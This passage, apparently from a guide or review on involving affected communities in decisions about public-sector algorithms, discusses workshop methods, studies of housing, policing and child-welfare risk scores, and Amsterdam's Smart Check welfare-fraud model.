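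The guidebook's main limitation for affected people is that they would mostly join at the fourth stage, after the agency has written a recommendation. It lists community members as possible attendees for the social and legal questions, but Kawakami and colleagues say that the current version does not directly support conversations between staff and the public. The procedure therefore resembles a careful internal review followed by a consultation. The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, but the 2024 paper describes the design process and has no results from the guidebook's use, so it can't show that any agency turned down a tool because of it.

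A benefits office could use the guidebook to rule out unworkable ideas and gather the facts that claimants will ask for. It should do this before writing a recommendation, and take the open questions to the claimants' workshop.

### Opening the session

Published sessions tend to last one to two hours, including a 90-minute protocol used in child welfare. The organiser has to decide how long to wait before mentioning the algorithm. If the facilitator begins with the algorithm's score, people will suggest improvements to the score. Asking "How could we make this fairer?" implies that the office will use it. Questions such as "What happened the last time the office checked your claim?" and "What would have helped?" allow answers that involve no software. But if the session never gets to the details of the algorithm, it will produce general worries about computers, which officials can easily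 dismiss.

A model's errors are easier to follow as counts than as rates. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Those rates make the software sound accurate, but it flags 800 fraudulent claims (80% of 1,000) and 4,950 honest ones (5% of 99,000), so about 86% of the people under investigation have done nothing wrong. A facilitator can lay out 50 cards to represent the people under investigation, turn over 43, and ask what should happen to those 43 people while they wait, which participants can answer without knowing any statistics.

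Mitchell Pham, chair of New Zealand's Digital Council, which advised the government, describes workshops held during the Covid-19 pandemic with groups that included ethnic communities, Māori and young people. The workshops opened with everyday scenarios, such as an algorithm that ranks patients for a kidney transplant, or one that estimates a daughter's risk of needing a welfare benefit after she leaves school. After hearing the scenarios, participants placed themselves on a "Comfort Board", a grid with trust on one axis and benefit on the other, and explained what would make them more comfortable.

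The Comfort Board's scenarios are deliberately incomplete, so that people will voice their own concerns and conditions. This is a good way to learn what people want to know about a system, but a poor test of whether they would accept a particular one, because someone may be uneasy only about the missing facts. The question "What would increase your comfort?" steers people towards conditions for acceptance, so the facilitator should also ask whether anything would increase it.

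### Comicboards on housing

In comicboarding, people complete a partly finished comic strip. It suits participants who read with difficulty or have little experience of brainstorming. Kuo and colleagues adapted it to the housing algorithm, which the county had been using for more than two years.

The county had housing for fewer than half of the people who needed it. When someone applied, the software pulled their records from a county database and predicted three things that might happen in the next 12 months if they stayed homeless: more than four emergency-room visits, at least one stay in a mental-health hospital, and at least one booking into jail. It used these predictions to give each applicant a score from 1 to 10, and those with higher scores joined the waiting lists for people at greater risk. Staff could use a questionnaire instead for people with less than 90 days of records,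 or where the score seemed wrong.

The researchers drew eight strips, one for each stage of building and using the system, from deciding what problem to solve to collecting feedback. Each strip set the scene and then left a panel blank with an open question, such as how to tell who is most at risk. After the participant answered, the researcher shared a few anonymous answers from other groups, which let homeless people, county workers and service providers respond to one another without meeting. The researcher then showed the final panel, which revealed what the county had done. If participants had seen the official design first, they would probably have commented on it instead of coming up with their own.

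Twenty-one people took part in individual sessions: 12 who were or had been homeless, five workers from nonprofits and four county workers. Their criticism was often specific. One county worker described a person who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops and moves into a tent. That person's health is probably worse than before, but the records now show fewer visits. Other people might go to the emergency room just to get out of the cold. A service provider thought a 25-year-old woman newly on the street would get a very low score although she was in more danger than someone who had been there for years. One nonprofit worker said of the county, "You should be worried about who's not in the waiting room". Street medical teams and free clinics do not keep the records the software needs, and people who distrust hospitals leave few records at all.

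Some participants noticed that hospital stays and jail bookings cost public bodies money, and suspected that the algorithm measured expense to the county more than harm to people. Others objected to ranking people at all, because they believed everyone has a right to housing, and wanted the county to build more of it or prevent homelessness. Several suggested other uses for the same data, such as finding services that a person qualifies for, or sparing people from repeating their story to every new official.

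These results are strong evidence against a belief that Kuo and colleagues encountered inside the county, that people without AI expertise have nothing useful to say about a complex system. Staff themselves had not been told how the system worked. One worker said a supervisor had passed on the developers' advice not to ask "what's in the sausage". The study is weaker as a model for sharing decisions, because the county had not committed to changing anything and participants met a researcher one at a time, so they couldn't form a common position or elect someone to argue for it. Still, the sessions led several service providers to contact the county about the problems they had found, and led one participant to decide to send in updated medical documents.

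### A crime map that people could adjust

Haque and colleagues gave their participants in Milwaukee a working application that mapped past crime. Police departments often use such maps to decide where to send patrols. Researchers can rarely get access to commercial versions, so the team built its own from public records of robberies, larcenies and motor thefts between 2012 and 2017. Sessions took place from May to August 2019 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The 60 participants were 39 community members, 14 people with a technical background and seven police officers.

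The map used kernel density estimation, which turns separate incidents into a smooth surface. Each crime becomes a small hill, and the software adds the hills together. With *n* crimes at places *sᵢ*, the estimated density at a place *s* is

*f(s) = (1 / nh²) Σ K((s − sᵢ) / h)*

where *K* is the shape of each hill and *h*, the bandwidth, is its width. The peaks are the "hotspots". Participants could change the shape, the bandwidth and the way the software measures distance.

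The choice of bandwidth can change how many hotspots a map shows, even when the crimes are the same. With the usual bell-shaped hill, two crimes produce separate peaks only if they are more than twice the bandwidth apart. Two thefts 0.015 map units apart, for example, form two hotspots at the application's default bandwidth of 0.005 but merge into one at 0.01, the widest setting available. Someone who has moved the bandwidth control and watched a hotspot disappear understands this effect without the formula.

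Participants estimated the number of hotspots on three maps of increasing complexity and placed five circles to show where patrol cars should go. Community members and technical participants mostly spread the cars out to cover more neighbourhoods. The officers put the cars closer together so they could back each other up quickly, and asked for more than five. They also reported significantly more hotspots than the algorithm did. People in both other groups experimented with the settings, but none of the officers changed them, even when the researchers encouraged them to.

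Haque and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives. That may be right, but the officers also said the map lacked information they needed, such as district boundaries, links between different crimes and findings from investigations on the ground. They may have seen little point in adjusting a tool that left these out. It is also unclear whether they "overestimated" the hotspots, because the algorithm's own count depends on the bandwidth. The study included seven officers, too few to settle these questions.

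In interviews after the exercise, community members asked whether police would use such maps to prevent crime or to write more tickets, and several feared racial profiling. A technical participant described a feedback loop in which more officers in an area record more offences there, which brings in still more officers. Others liked the map and could imagine using it to choose a home. An officer pointed out that the data also reflect the public's prejudices, because police have to respond when someone reports a "suspicious" person who is merely Black and out walking.

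A working tool therefore made a technical choice visible and gave people something concrete to argue about. But the exercise covered only where to send patrol cars, so a participant who would have preferred a youth worker or better street lighting could say so only in the interview. Some people also said that seeing how the map worked helped them to trust it. An organiser should be careful with that reaction, because people were responding to a researchers' replica, and their trust might carry over to a police system that nobody outside the department can inspect. Participants were also frustrated that they couldn't compare two maps side by side, and a few resorted to taking screenshots.

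### Future workshops

Both techniques begin with an existing or imagined algorithm, while a future workshop begins with a complaint. The writer Robert Jungk and his colleague Norbert Müllert set out the method in *Future Workshops* (1987). They meant it for citizens who wanted a say in plans that experts would otherwise make for them. The workshop has three main phases, which might go like this for the benefits office.

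In the critique phase, claimants say what is wrong with the way the office checks claims. The facilitator writes their complaints as short statements on large sheets of paper, and nobody defends the office. The group then sorts the statements and votes for the most important, which might be "We have to send the same documents three times" or "Payments stop before anyone has spoken to us."

In the fantasy phase, participants imagine a service without the problems they complained about, ignoring money, law and existing computer systems for now. They might imagine that every claimant has one caseworker who knows the file, and that the office always phones before it stops a payment.

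In the implementation phase, the group considers practical constraints again. It asks what stands in the way of its best ideas, who could remove the obstacles, and what to do first. A phone call before each suspension might be too expensive for the whole city but possible as a three-month trial in one district. The group can consider a fraud score at this stage as one option among several, and the score has to address the problems that claimants have identified.

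This order makes it easy for a group to conclude that no algorithm is needed, because the group has to justify including one. In Denmark, social-work research on digital technology in child welfare has combined future workshops with interviews and observation to involve both families and practitioners. For public-sector algorithms, though, the argument for the method rests mainly on this order, and less on measured results like those that Kuo or Haque and their colleagues report.

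The fantasy phase of a future workshop can feel frivolous, or even cruel, to someone who may lose their home next month. The implementation phase needs someone who knows the budget and the law, but an official who attends from the start will inhibit the critique. One solution is for the official to join only for that last phase. The workshop has failed if it ends with a list of wishes and no record of who will act on them or when. If nobody has discussed the score in detail, the office could also claim that it heard no objection to it. The facilitator should therefore ask participants directly whether they object to the score before they leave, and record their answers.

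### Analysing what people said

After the sessions, the organiser must turn hours of recordings into findings. Kuo's and Haque's teams both used thematic analysis, in which researchers read the transcripts, attach short labels, called codes, to passages, and group the codes into themes. Three members of Kuo's team coded about 38 hours of recordings, with at least two people on each transcript. They grouped the resulting 1,023 codes into 65 themes, then 10 broader ones, and finally three: the wish for chances to give feedback, feedback on the design, and feedback on how the county used the system.

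The researchers didn't calculate how often the coders agreed, although this is common practice. They used reflexive thematic analysis, in which coders are supposed to bring different perspectives and develop the codes through discussion. Agreement scores also have limits, since two coders can make the same mistake. But without a score, a sceptical official has less reason to trust the result, so the organiser should keep a record that links every theme to the passages behind it.

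Coding can also obscure an objection to the whole system. Suppose a claimant says, "They stopped my money because a computer thought I'd moved too often. I don't want it fixed, I want it gone." One analyst might code this as a concern about accuracy, another as a request for human oversight. Either code would turn the remark into a request to improve the score, which the claimant explicitly rejected. "Should not exist" needs its own code, and the report should quote the speaker. Analysts should not apply that code to an angry story about a stopped payment unless the claimant also objects to scoring itself.

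Broad themes tend to hide disagreement. "Participants raised concerns about race" would be true of the housing study, but it would hide the fact that some wanted the algorithm to consider race and others did not. The report template in the Situate AI Guidebook has a place for counter-arguments, and *Deciding how to respond* recommends an argument log, a structured record of arguments, judgements and counter-judgements. The log should show which group each position came from. "Views were mixed" would be misleading if all the claimants opposed a score and all the managers supported it. The organiser also should not use counts from the workshop to estimate what percentage of all claimants hold a view, because people recruited through flyers or shelters are not a random sample.

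Participants should see the findings before the office does, or at least at the same time. Kuo's team checked its interpretation of quotations with the people quoted. New Zealand's Digital Council prepared summaries of two town-hall events with Māori stakeholders to send to attendees. Checking takes time and can lead people to withdraw a vivid quotation, but a careless quotation could end up in their case file.

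People who take part in these events often hear nothing afterwards. A county worker and a service provider told Kuo and colleagues that there had been meetings about the housing algorithm before it went live, but no follow-up. A community advocate made the same complaint to Kawakami and colleagues about agencies in general. Saxena and colleagues list lack of follow-up among the weaknesses of current methods. They point to Boston, where the city's Smart City Playbook was used to track feedback by documenting the changes officials made to project plans. The benefits office could use a single page to list each recommendation, the director's answer and what has changed since. If the page listed no changes, it would show that the workshop had no influence.

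### The work of organising

Preparation and analysis take far more labour than the sessions themselves. Kuo's team paid its 21 participants $1,260 in total. If coding takes a modest four hours per hour of recording, two coders would need about 300 hours between them for 38 hours of material, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. This estimate excludes drawing the strips, reading the county's technical reports, recruiting participants and writing up.

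People who run these processes have begun to write about the strain. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, reviewed 26 papers on participatory AI and social justice, selected from 202 in leading venues for research on computing and its users. They describe struggling in their own work to reconcile their ideals with the short timetables and restricted resources of funded research. According to the literature they discuss, organisers should learn a community's history, negotiate consent, build long-term relationships and examine their own privilege. Projects seldom allow enough time for this, and Lupetti and her co-authors think that most participatory AI ends up as performance. Their account draws on their own experience and other people's criticism. It doesn't measure workload, but it is consistent with the figures from the housing study.

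Part of the burden is emotional. In *Reimagining Data Work*, participants used the weekly hour to talk to the research team about personal struggles as well as the articles. This showed trust, but it was also work for whoever was listening. Villari and Scupelli (2026), in *Reframing Participation*, conclude from projects on subjects such as migration, prison and ageing that inclusion depends on sustained "relational labor", the effort of building and maintaining relationships. Some of this work falls on people outside the project. An organiser who recruits through a homeless shelter uses its staff's time, which may not be included in the budget. Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, warn that participation can even conceal labour.

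Lack of resources is a real constraint, but it can also serve as an excuse for a process that gives participants no influence. The organiser can cut the number of sessions or the length of the report and still do useful work. Cutting pay, interpreters or follow-up does more damage, because it shifts the burden to participants or leaves them without an answer. Mushkani writes that many participatory projects depend on training, facilitation, translation and sustained pay, among other things. The budget should also cover a second facilitator, who can leave the room with someone in distress, and staff time for several months after the last session, so that someone is still there to ask for the director's reply when it is due.

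## Two studies of child-welfare risk scores, with and without the agency

Two workshop studies of predictive risk models in American child welfare differ in whether the researchers worked with an agency. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, partnered with an agency and asked participants about design scenarios. Stapleton and colleagues (2022) worked independently and asked whether agencies should use the models at all. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, co-wrote both papers, so they do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

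| | Brown and colleagues | Stapleton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | A child-protection agency | No agency; a parents' organisation helped to recruit and facilitate |
| Participants | 83 people from families, agencies and service providers | 35 people, mostly investigated parents and caseworkers |
| What they discussed | Scenarios about particular design choices | Whether to use the models, and what else might protect children |
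| The researchers' advice | More transparency and better communication | Stop using the models and work with affected families |

### Design scenarios with an agency

Toi Āria, the New Zealand design team that devised the Comfort Board, ran the workshops with Auckland University of Technology and two American universities. According to the team's web page *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, named after the 2019 paper, the workshops took place in the United States in 2018.

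According to Stapleton and colleagues, the workshops were meant to help the agency develop a risk model. A professional association for data-mining researchers provided the seed funding. The wider project also included workshops in New Zealand. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government* describes it as a pilot to see whether community views could inform guidelines for the "trusted use" of algorithms, an aim that assumes agencies will use them.

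Three of the five researchers also had links to an existing model, the Allegheny tool. Rhema Vaithianathan led the team that built it, as the Centre for Social Data Analytics reported in 2020. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, which Vaithianathan wrote with Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), is about the same tool. Researchers with this experience can answer participants' technical questions, but they have a reason to hope that people will accept such models.

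In one scenario, an agency might offer young mothers supportive services, such as home visits. Chouldechova (2020) summarises the reactions in a set of slides, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*. Participants approved of the offer, but they saw it as a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, and "4 in 5" seemed a bigger threat. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

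An agency could respond by leaving the tool out of its letters while continuing to score mothers, or it could conclude that participants did not want it to score mothers at all. Asking participants what to tell the mother cannot show which response they would prefer. The first response would hide the score from the person it describes, which is hard to reconcile with the greater transparency that Brown and colleagues recommend.

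Brown and colleagues' main finding was that general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to people's low comfort with algorithms. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) describes this finding more specifically, tracing participants' discomfort to decisions that focus on families' deficits, perpetuate bias and add to distrust. Besides transparency and communication, Brown and colleagues advised researchers to encourage positive relationships between caseworkers and families. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) summarises their advice as working with public agencies to develop systems that communities are more comfortable with.

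This advice is useful to an agency that writes to parents, because a mother who reads a statistic as a threat may turn down a home visit she would otherwise have wanted. But comfort is a poor measure of whether a system is good, since people can have good reasons to be uncomfortable. If an agency removes children too readily, a parent is right to distrust it, and a clearer leaflet would not change how it treats her. An agency could also improve all four kinds of perceived justice listed in Chouldechova's slides without asking whether it needed a score: fair procedures, fair outcomes, enough explanation, and respectful treatment by officials.

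### Seven workshops without an agency

Stapleton and colleagues held seven workshops over Zoom, each with four to seven people, and paid participants $50. Each session began with 10 minutes on how the models work and where agencies use them. A 60-minute discussion followed, built around three questions:

- What would an ideal system for protecting children achieve?
- What are the pros and cons of predictive risk models?
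- What would workers and interventions look like in an ideal system?

Only one of these questions mentions the models, so participants could also talk about child protection in general. In a final 20-minute design activity, each participant wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the agencies, and shared two of them. The group then discussed where it agreed and made a joint list, but did not have to reach consensus.

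The researchers held two of the workshops for parents only, to reduce conflict and power imbalances, and leaders of the parents' organisation helped to facilitate them. The researchers asked participants whether an agency had ever investigated them, but not about anything more painful, such as losing a child to foster care. The shared documents stayed open from one workshop to the next, so later groups could comment and build on the ideas of people they had never met. This meant that the seven groups did not reach their views independently.

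In ten minutes, participants can learn what goes into a score and who sees it, but not enough to judge whether a model predicts better than a checklist. Only two had significant technical knowledge of the models. Most of the objections, however, were about what agencies would do with the scores.

### The survey

Participants filled in a short survey before and after the workshop. Of the 32 who responded, 19 disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes in child welfare, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one did. The three participants missing from these totals appear to be parents who had been investigated, at least two of whom strongly criticised the models in discussion, so the survey may slightly understate the opposition in the workshops.

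It is unclear how much the workshops influenced these answers. The paper's main text says they did not significantly change participants' views, but an appendix says 19 people moved from neutral to disagreeing that the tools would improve outcomes. If the appendix is correct and the same 32 people answered both times, all 19 who disagreed afterwards had started out neutral. Before the workshops, 27 people would have been neutral, five would have agreed and nobody would have disagreed.

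That would be a large change, yet most participants said the workshop had barely changed their views. Perhaps someone copied the final total of 19 into the wrong sentence. Or perhaps many participants had no opinion of the models until they heard how they worked, and then based one on what they already thought of the agencies. The second possibility would not discredit the result, because discussion is supposed to help people form opinions, but it would make the content of the discussion more important, and the schedule had no slot for someone to argue in favour of the models. The figure of 26 is more reliable, because answers to that question did not change.

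### Why most participants opposed the models

Parents and workers both said that agencies often punished families when they should have supported them. A caseworker in California pointed out that a mother on welfare received $300 to $400 a month, while a foster parent in the same county received at least $1,000. One mother said that when she called a domestic-violence hotline for help, the call led to an investigation and the agency removed her child. She feared that the models would bring more monitoring to Black, brown and poor communities, and that parents already fighting an agency would also "have to fight this computer system".

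Workers worried that if a child died after a caseworker had disagreed with a model, managers could blame the caseworker by saying the model had shown what the family needed. A caseworker who expected this would have a reason to follow the score even when it seemed wrong.

Several participants also questioned what the data measured. The director of a private agency, who had been in foster care as a child, said that six open cases meant the system had failed to help a family six times. A model would typically treat the same six cases as evidence about the parents. An attorney suggested that the models might be measuring the extent of racism or surveillance.

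Some of these objections are predictions that a workshop cannot test. Whether a model leads to more investigations depends on where the agency sets the threshold and how many investigators it has. Participants acknowledged part of this when they said that greater efficiency would help if it got families out of the system sooner, but do harm if it brought more families in. But they also knew first-hand how agencies had used the information they already held in dealing with families, which developers cannot learn from administrative records alone.

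### What they proposed instead

The proposal with the widest support, from twelve participants, was to use data to evaluate parts of the child-welfare system, such as caseworkers, foster homes, services and the people who report families. Others suggested studying families who had successfully fought an agency, so that other parents could use the same strategies, or helping parent advocates check agencies' claims about a parent. These ideas need no new kind of technology, but they need records that the agencies control, which Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge are not always easy to get.

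An administrator and a caseworker proposed software for mandated reporters (teachers, doctors and others whom the law requires to report suspected abuse). It would advise them when not to report a family and when to contact a support service instead. This would reduce the number of families investigated. But it might repeat some of a risk model's problems, since someone would have to decide which cases did not need a report, and wrong advice could leave a child in danger.

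Nine participants wanted governments to give money directly to families or communities instead of spending it on agencies or models. Stapleton and colleagues note that Allegheny County paid its tool's developers more than $1 million and had further costs for training and data entry. With $1 million, a government could give 1,000 families a single payment of $1,000 each. That might prevent some neglect caused by poverty, but hotline staff would still have to decide which reports to investigate.

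Better staffing would address that decision more directly. Participants suggested more careful hiring, better training and supervision, higher pay, smaller caseloads, and decisions by teams instead of individuals. Agencies have adopted models partly to cope with large numbers of reports, so giving workers more time would address one reason for using them. A retired administrator added that workers who felt well supported stayed longer, which would leave fewer cases to inexperienced staff.

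Participants disagreed about using models to offer help. Some liked the idea of using a score to decide who gets priority for childcare, housing or other services. Others feared that families would come under more surveillance if an agency or a mandated reporter provided the help. One participant said that "people can't ask for help without a report". An administrator suggested calling families "high need" instead of "high risk", but several others objected to any label from a model. They cared more about who held the score and what that person could do with it.

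Many people who opposed the models still suggested ways to improve them. Ten participants wanted developers to leave out demographics and postcodes, so that a parent would not look dangerous because of the neighbours' histories. Others asked for strict limits on how agencies could use the data, regular evaluation of the effects on racial disparities, more attention to families' strengths, and a larger role for affected families in decisions about technology. Stapleton and colleagues think people made these suggestions because they did not expect their objections to stop the agencies. If so, an organiser cannot treat the suggestions as consent to the system.

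### The case for using the models in the meantime

A few participants thought the models could help. One, who worked in licensing for a human-services department, wanted larger reforms to deal with discrimination but expected them to take a long time. This participant thought that, in the meantime, a model with the right data might take some of the subjective bias out of daily decisions. Three others also thought models could bring small benefits alongside wider changes. All four worked in child welfare, and two had also been investigated.

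Their argument is hard to dismiss, because staff have to handle today's reports under today's laws and budgets. The alternatives also have biases. Some participants recommended checklists and structured guides for caseworkers, while others said workers manipulated these tools. One caseworker admitted to often overriding a checklist so that a visit due within 10 days became an immediate response. Supporters of the models could fairly cite this as an example of inconsistent human judgement.

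The argument's weakness is that a temporary tool may stay in place for decades. When the researchers showed the retired administrator a list of the models' pros and cons, she said the groundwork for an earlier checklist had been the same, and wondered why the idea had come back. If a model eases the pressure on an agency, officials may also feel less need to hire staff or change the law. But the time saved on easy cases could instead go to families who need more attention. The workshops cannot show which is more likely. Finding out would require following agencies after they adopted a model and comparing their staffing, caseloads and use of investigations with those of similar agencies that did not.

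Participants also disagreed about whether child-protection agencies should exist. At the end of one workshop, all four participants, who worked in child welfare, agreed that abolishing the agencies would be best. Several parents who had strongly criticised the agencies wanted to shrink and reform them instead. Two of the four workers would still have allowed predictive tools after abolition, while one parent wanted to reform the agencies but abolish the models. These people's opinions of the models did not simply follow from distrust of the agency, which complicates Brown and colleagues' explanation, although distrust may still matter for most people.

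Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use the models. They use Eric Baumer and Six Silberman's test for when not to build a technology, which considers whether it does more harm than good and whether something simpler could replace it. The survey alone would not support such a strong conclusion, since 13 of the 32 respondents either agreed that the tools would help or were neutral. The case depends more on the participants' reasons and on whether the alternatives would work.

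### Who took part

Stapleton and colleagues recruited 23 people by snowball sampling. They emailed a form to contacts who worked in child protection or taught social work, who shared it through their networks. This is a practical way to find caseworkers who will talk about their employers, but it tends to reach people who know one another and may think alike. They also wrote in the invitation that the groups would identify people's "concerns" about predictive technologies, which may have appealed more to critics.

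Another 13 recruits came through a contact at an organisation for parents affected by child protection. The two routes add up to 36 people, including one who attended only part of a workshop and whom the researchers left out of the results. The paper lists 14 investigated parents, so nearly all of them probably came through this organisation. The organisation also trains parent advocates, and most of the parents were advocates, trainers or leaders of advocacy groups.

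Trained advocates know many cases besides their own and may be less afraid to criticise an agency, but they may also share an organisation's view of what is wrong. A parent who found an investigation helpful, or who wanted nothing more to do with the subject, would be unlikely to hear of the study. The workers were probably unusual too. Stapleton and colleagues were surprised by how often workers and parents agreed, and suggest that critical workers may have been more likely to volunteer. Four of those who worked in child welfare had been investigated themselves, so the two groups overlapped.

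The most important gap concerns the children. The workshops included one former foster child and one adoptee, and excluded anyone under 18. Parents are most likely to have experienced an unnecessary investigation, while children may suffer from an unnecessary removal or from abuse that nobody investigates. No participant could speak from experience as a child whom an agency had failed to protect. The one former foster child who took part was among the critics of the models, so others with that background would not necessarily favour them. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that former foster children may have different views and suggest future studies focused on them.

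The researchers did not restrict the study to one place, and most participants lived in New York or California. The results therefore do not show how the residents of any one county judge that county's model.

### What the comparison can show

The two studies differed in scope, sample and sponsor, so they cannot establish whether people reject risk models when asked whether to use them but suggest improvements when asked how to design them. Advocates from a parents' organisation might have rejected the models even if Brown and colleagues had shown them the design scenarios. Brown and colleagues' 83 participants might have rejected the models if someone independent had asked them the broader question. A parent may also speak differently when an agency is involved, whatever the question.

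The researchers' aims could have affected what they reported. Brown and colleagues were looking for ways to make people more comfortable. Stapleton and colleagues took inspiration from people who want to abolish child-protection agencies, and centred their work on affected communities. If both teams heard the same angry remark about a score, Brown's team might report it as low comfort and Stapleton's as opposition.

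Researchers could run a better test by recruiting one pool of parents, former foster children and caseworkers and randomly assigning them to groups. Half the groups would discuss how to design a model, and half whether to have one. In each half, some groups would have an agency as a partner and some would not. Researchers could then separate the effect of the question from the effect of the agency's involvement. They would need many groups, because people in the same workshop influence one another, and seven sessions would be too few for four conditions.

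Both teams found distrust of the agencies and heard worries about biased workers and biased data. These shared findings are more convincing because the studies had different partners, samples and questions, so a single choice of method is unlikely to have produced them. An agency that wants to use a risk model should expect these objections, whoever runs its workshops.

A third study shows how much a narrower question can leave out. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 parents and social workers about what would make such a model fair. Both Chouldechova and Logan Stapleton were among the researchers. Participants used an interactive display to compare pairs of cases and to see how the model's predictions varied between groups. They also considered three definitions of fairness:

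- Under unawareness, the model does not use a sensitive fact such as race.
- Under statistical parity, the model rates the same share of each group as high-risk.
- Under equalized odds, the model makes errors at the same rate in each group.

Suppose two groups each have 100 families, with 20 truly high-risk families in the first and 10 in the second. A model flags half of the high-risk families and 10% of the others in each group. It flags 18 families in the first group (10 + 8) and 14 in the second (5 + 9). The model satisfies equalized odds because its error rates are the same for both groups, but not statistical parity because it flags a larger share of the first group.

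Cheng and colleagues' participants slightly preferred equalized odds, but agreed with one another in few of the scenarios when they compared individual cases. Many people in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops instead wanted something closer to unawareness, with no demographics or postcodes. Removing that data may not remove the bias, since other records can also reveal a family's race or poverty. Some researchers also argue that developers need demographic data to reduce disparities.

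A model could have the equal error rates that equalized odds requires and still reproduce unfair removals, because developers usually have to calculate those rates from a proxy outcome such as removal. Participants in the independent workshops objected to this reliance on the agency's past decisions. Interviewing parents about definitions of fairness can help a developer who is already building a model, but a parent's preference for one definition doesn't show that they want the model.

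### Independence and influence

Stapleton and colleagues could ask broader questions because no agency had to approve them. Agencies that work with researchers have often already chosen to use an algorithm, or have to use one, which limits what the researchers can offer participants. But Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that their independence also meant agencies had no reason to listen to the study's suggestions.

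The paper places its workshops above earlier ones on Arnstein's ladder because of their scope, but acknowledges that they may have redistributed less power. Power matters more than scope here, because the ladder's rungs measure what participants can insist on. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that researchers with an agency partner may have more influence over a model's design, but they give no example of a partnership that changed one.

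Independence from the agency did not guarantee trust. The researchers told participants that no agency was running or funding the study, but one attorney suspected that the models' inventors had commissioned it to learn how to answer objections. The attorney was wrong about the sponsor, but the suspicion had some basis, since Chouldechova, one of the researchers, had written about the Allegheny tool with its developers. A parent asked Stapleton, who led the workshops, whether the work was for families or for an academic career. The team had consulted affected parents on the study's design, but participants still had good reason to ask who would benefit. The researchers acknowledge that they receive academic credit for participants' ideas because they kept the participants anonymous to protect them.

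The researchers propose working with groups of parents or workers that are independent of an agency but can put pressure on it. This resembles the Scandinavian projects, in which the union existed before the research and could use the results afterwards. In the child-welfare study, the parents' organisation helped with recruitment and facilitation, but Stapleton and colleagues describe no plan for it to negotiate with an agency over the findings. A stronger version would let such an organisation help choose the questions, own the results and decide which officials to confront with them. The researchers would then have to accept that the organisation might campaign with the findings or not want to publish some of them.

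Some groups were already campaigning, including JMacForFamilies, a New York organisation that supported a state bill to require the collection of data on people who report families. The bill resembles the participants' proposal to use data to scrutinise the system. Unlike a workshop, a legislature can compel an agency to comply. In a workshop proposal later in 2022, Stapleton and colleagues pointed out that opposing local governments altogether is difficult because poor and homeless people have few other places to go for help.

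Keddell (2026) writes in *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare* that agencies in several countries or regions still use predictive tools to sort reports of abuse. Promoters still claim that the tools improve accuracy, while critics argue that scores based on past data entrench social bias.

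## Amsterdam's welfare check: a council of affected people says stop

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam had a formal channel to the city, unlike the parents and caseworkers in the independent American workshops, who had none to the agencies they criticised. The Participation Council, a standing body of up to 15 recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city on work and benefits. In March 2022 it told the city to stop developing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), an algorithm that would select welfare applications for investigation. The city changed the design and carried on. An elected official ended the project 20 months later, after a live trial.

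The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code, its documents and several versions of the model. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reconstructed the project for MIT Technology Review in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, which the Pulitzer Center also published. Most of the figures come from a companion analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

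### What the city wanted

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the same year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam itself had used a scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk.

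In the existing process, a caseworker read each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments could be late during an investigation. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, gave Guo and colleagues figures showing that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong.

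Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first selection, flagging fewer people but finding problems in a larger share of them. The city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent debt more than to catch fraudsters, because people who receive too much benefit have to pay it back. The city explained in its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, that one employee would check whether a flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide the claim.

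The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows roughly how much each fact raises or lowers a score. The final version used 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The claimant in the earlier example, who kept moving to escape a violent partner, would have had good reason to ask about the number of addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks.

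The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model had therefore learned from people staff already suspected, but would have to judge ordinary applicants, most of whom nobody suspected.

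### The Participation Council's answer

City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), published on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes a detailed presentation on the algorithm's purpose, data, variables and possible bias, followed by questions and discussion. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the late 1970s, recalled wanting to know whether the system would help or hurt her. "We distrusted it from the start," she told Guo and colleagues. Two more meetings did not change the members' minds.

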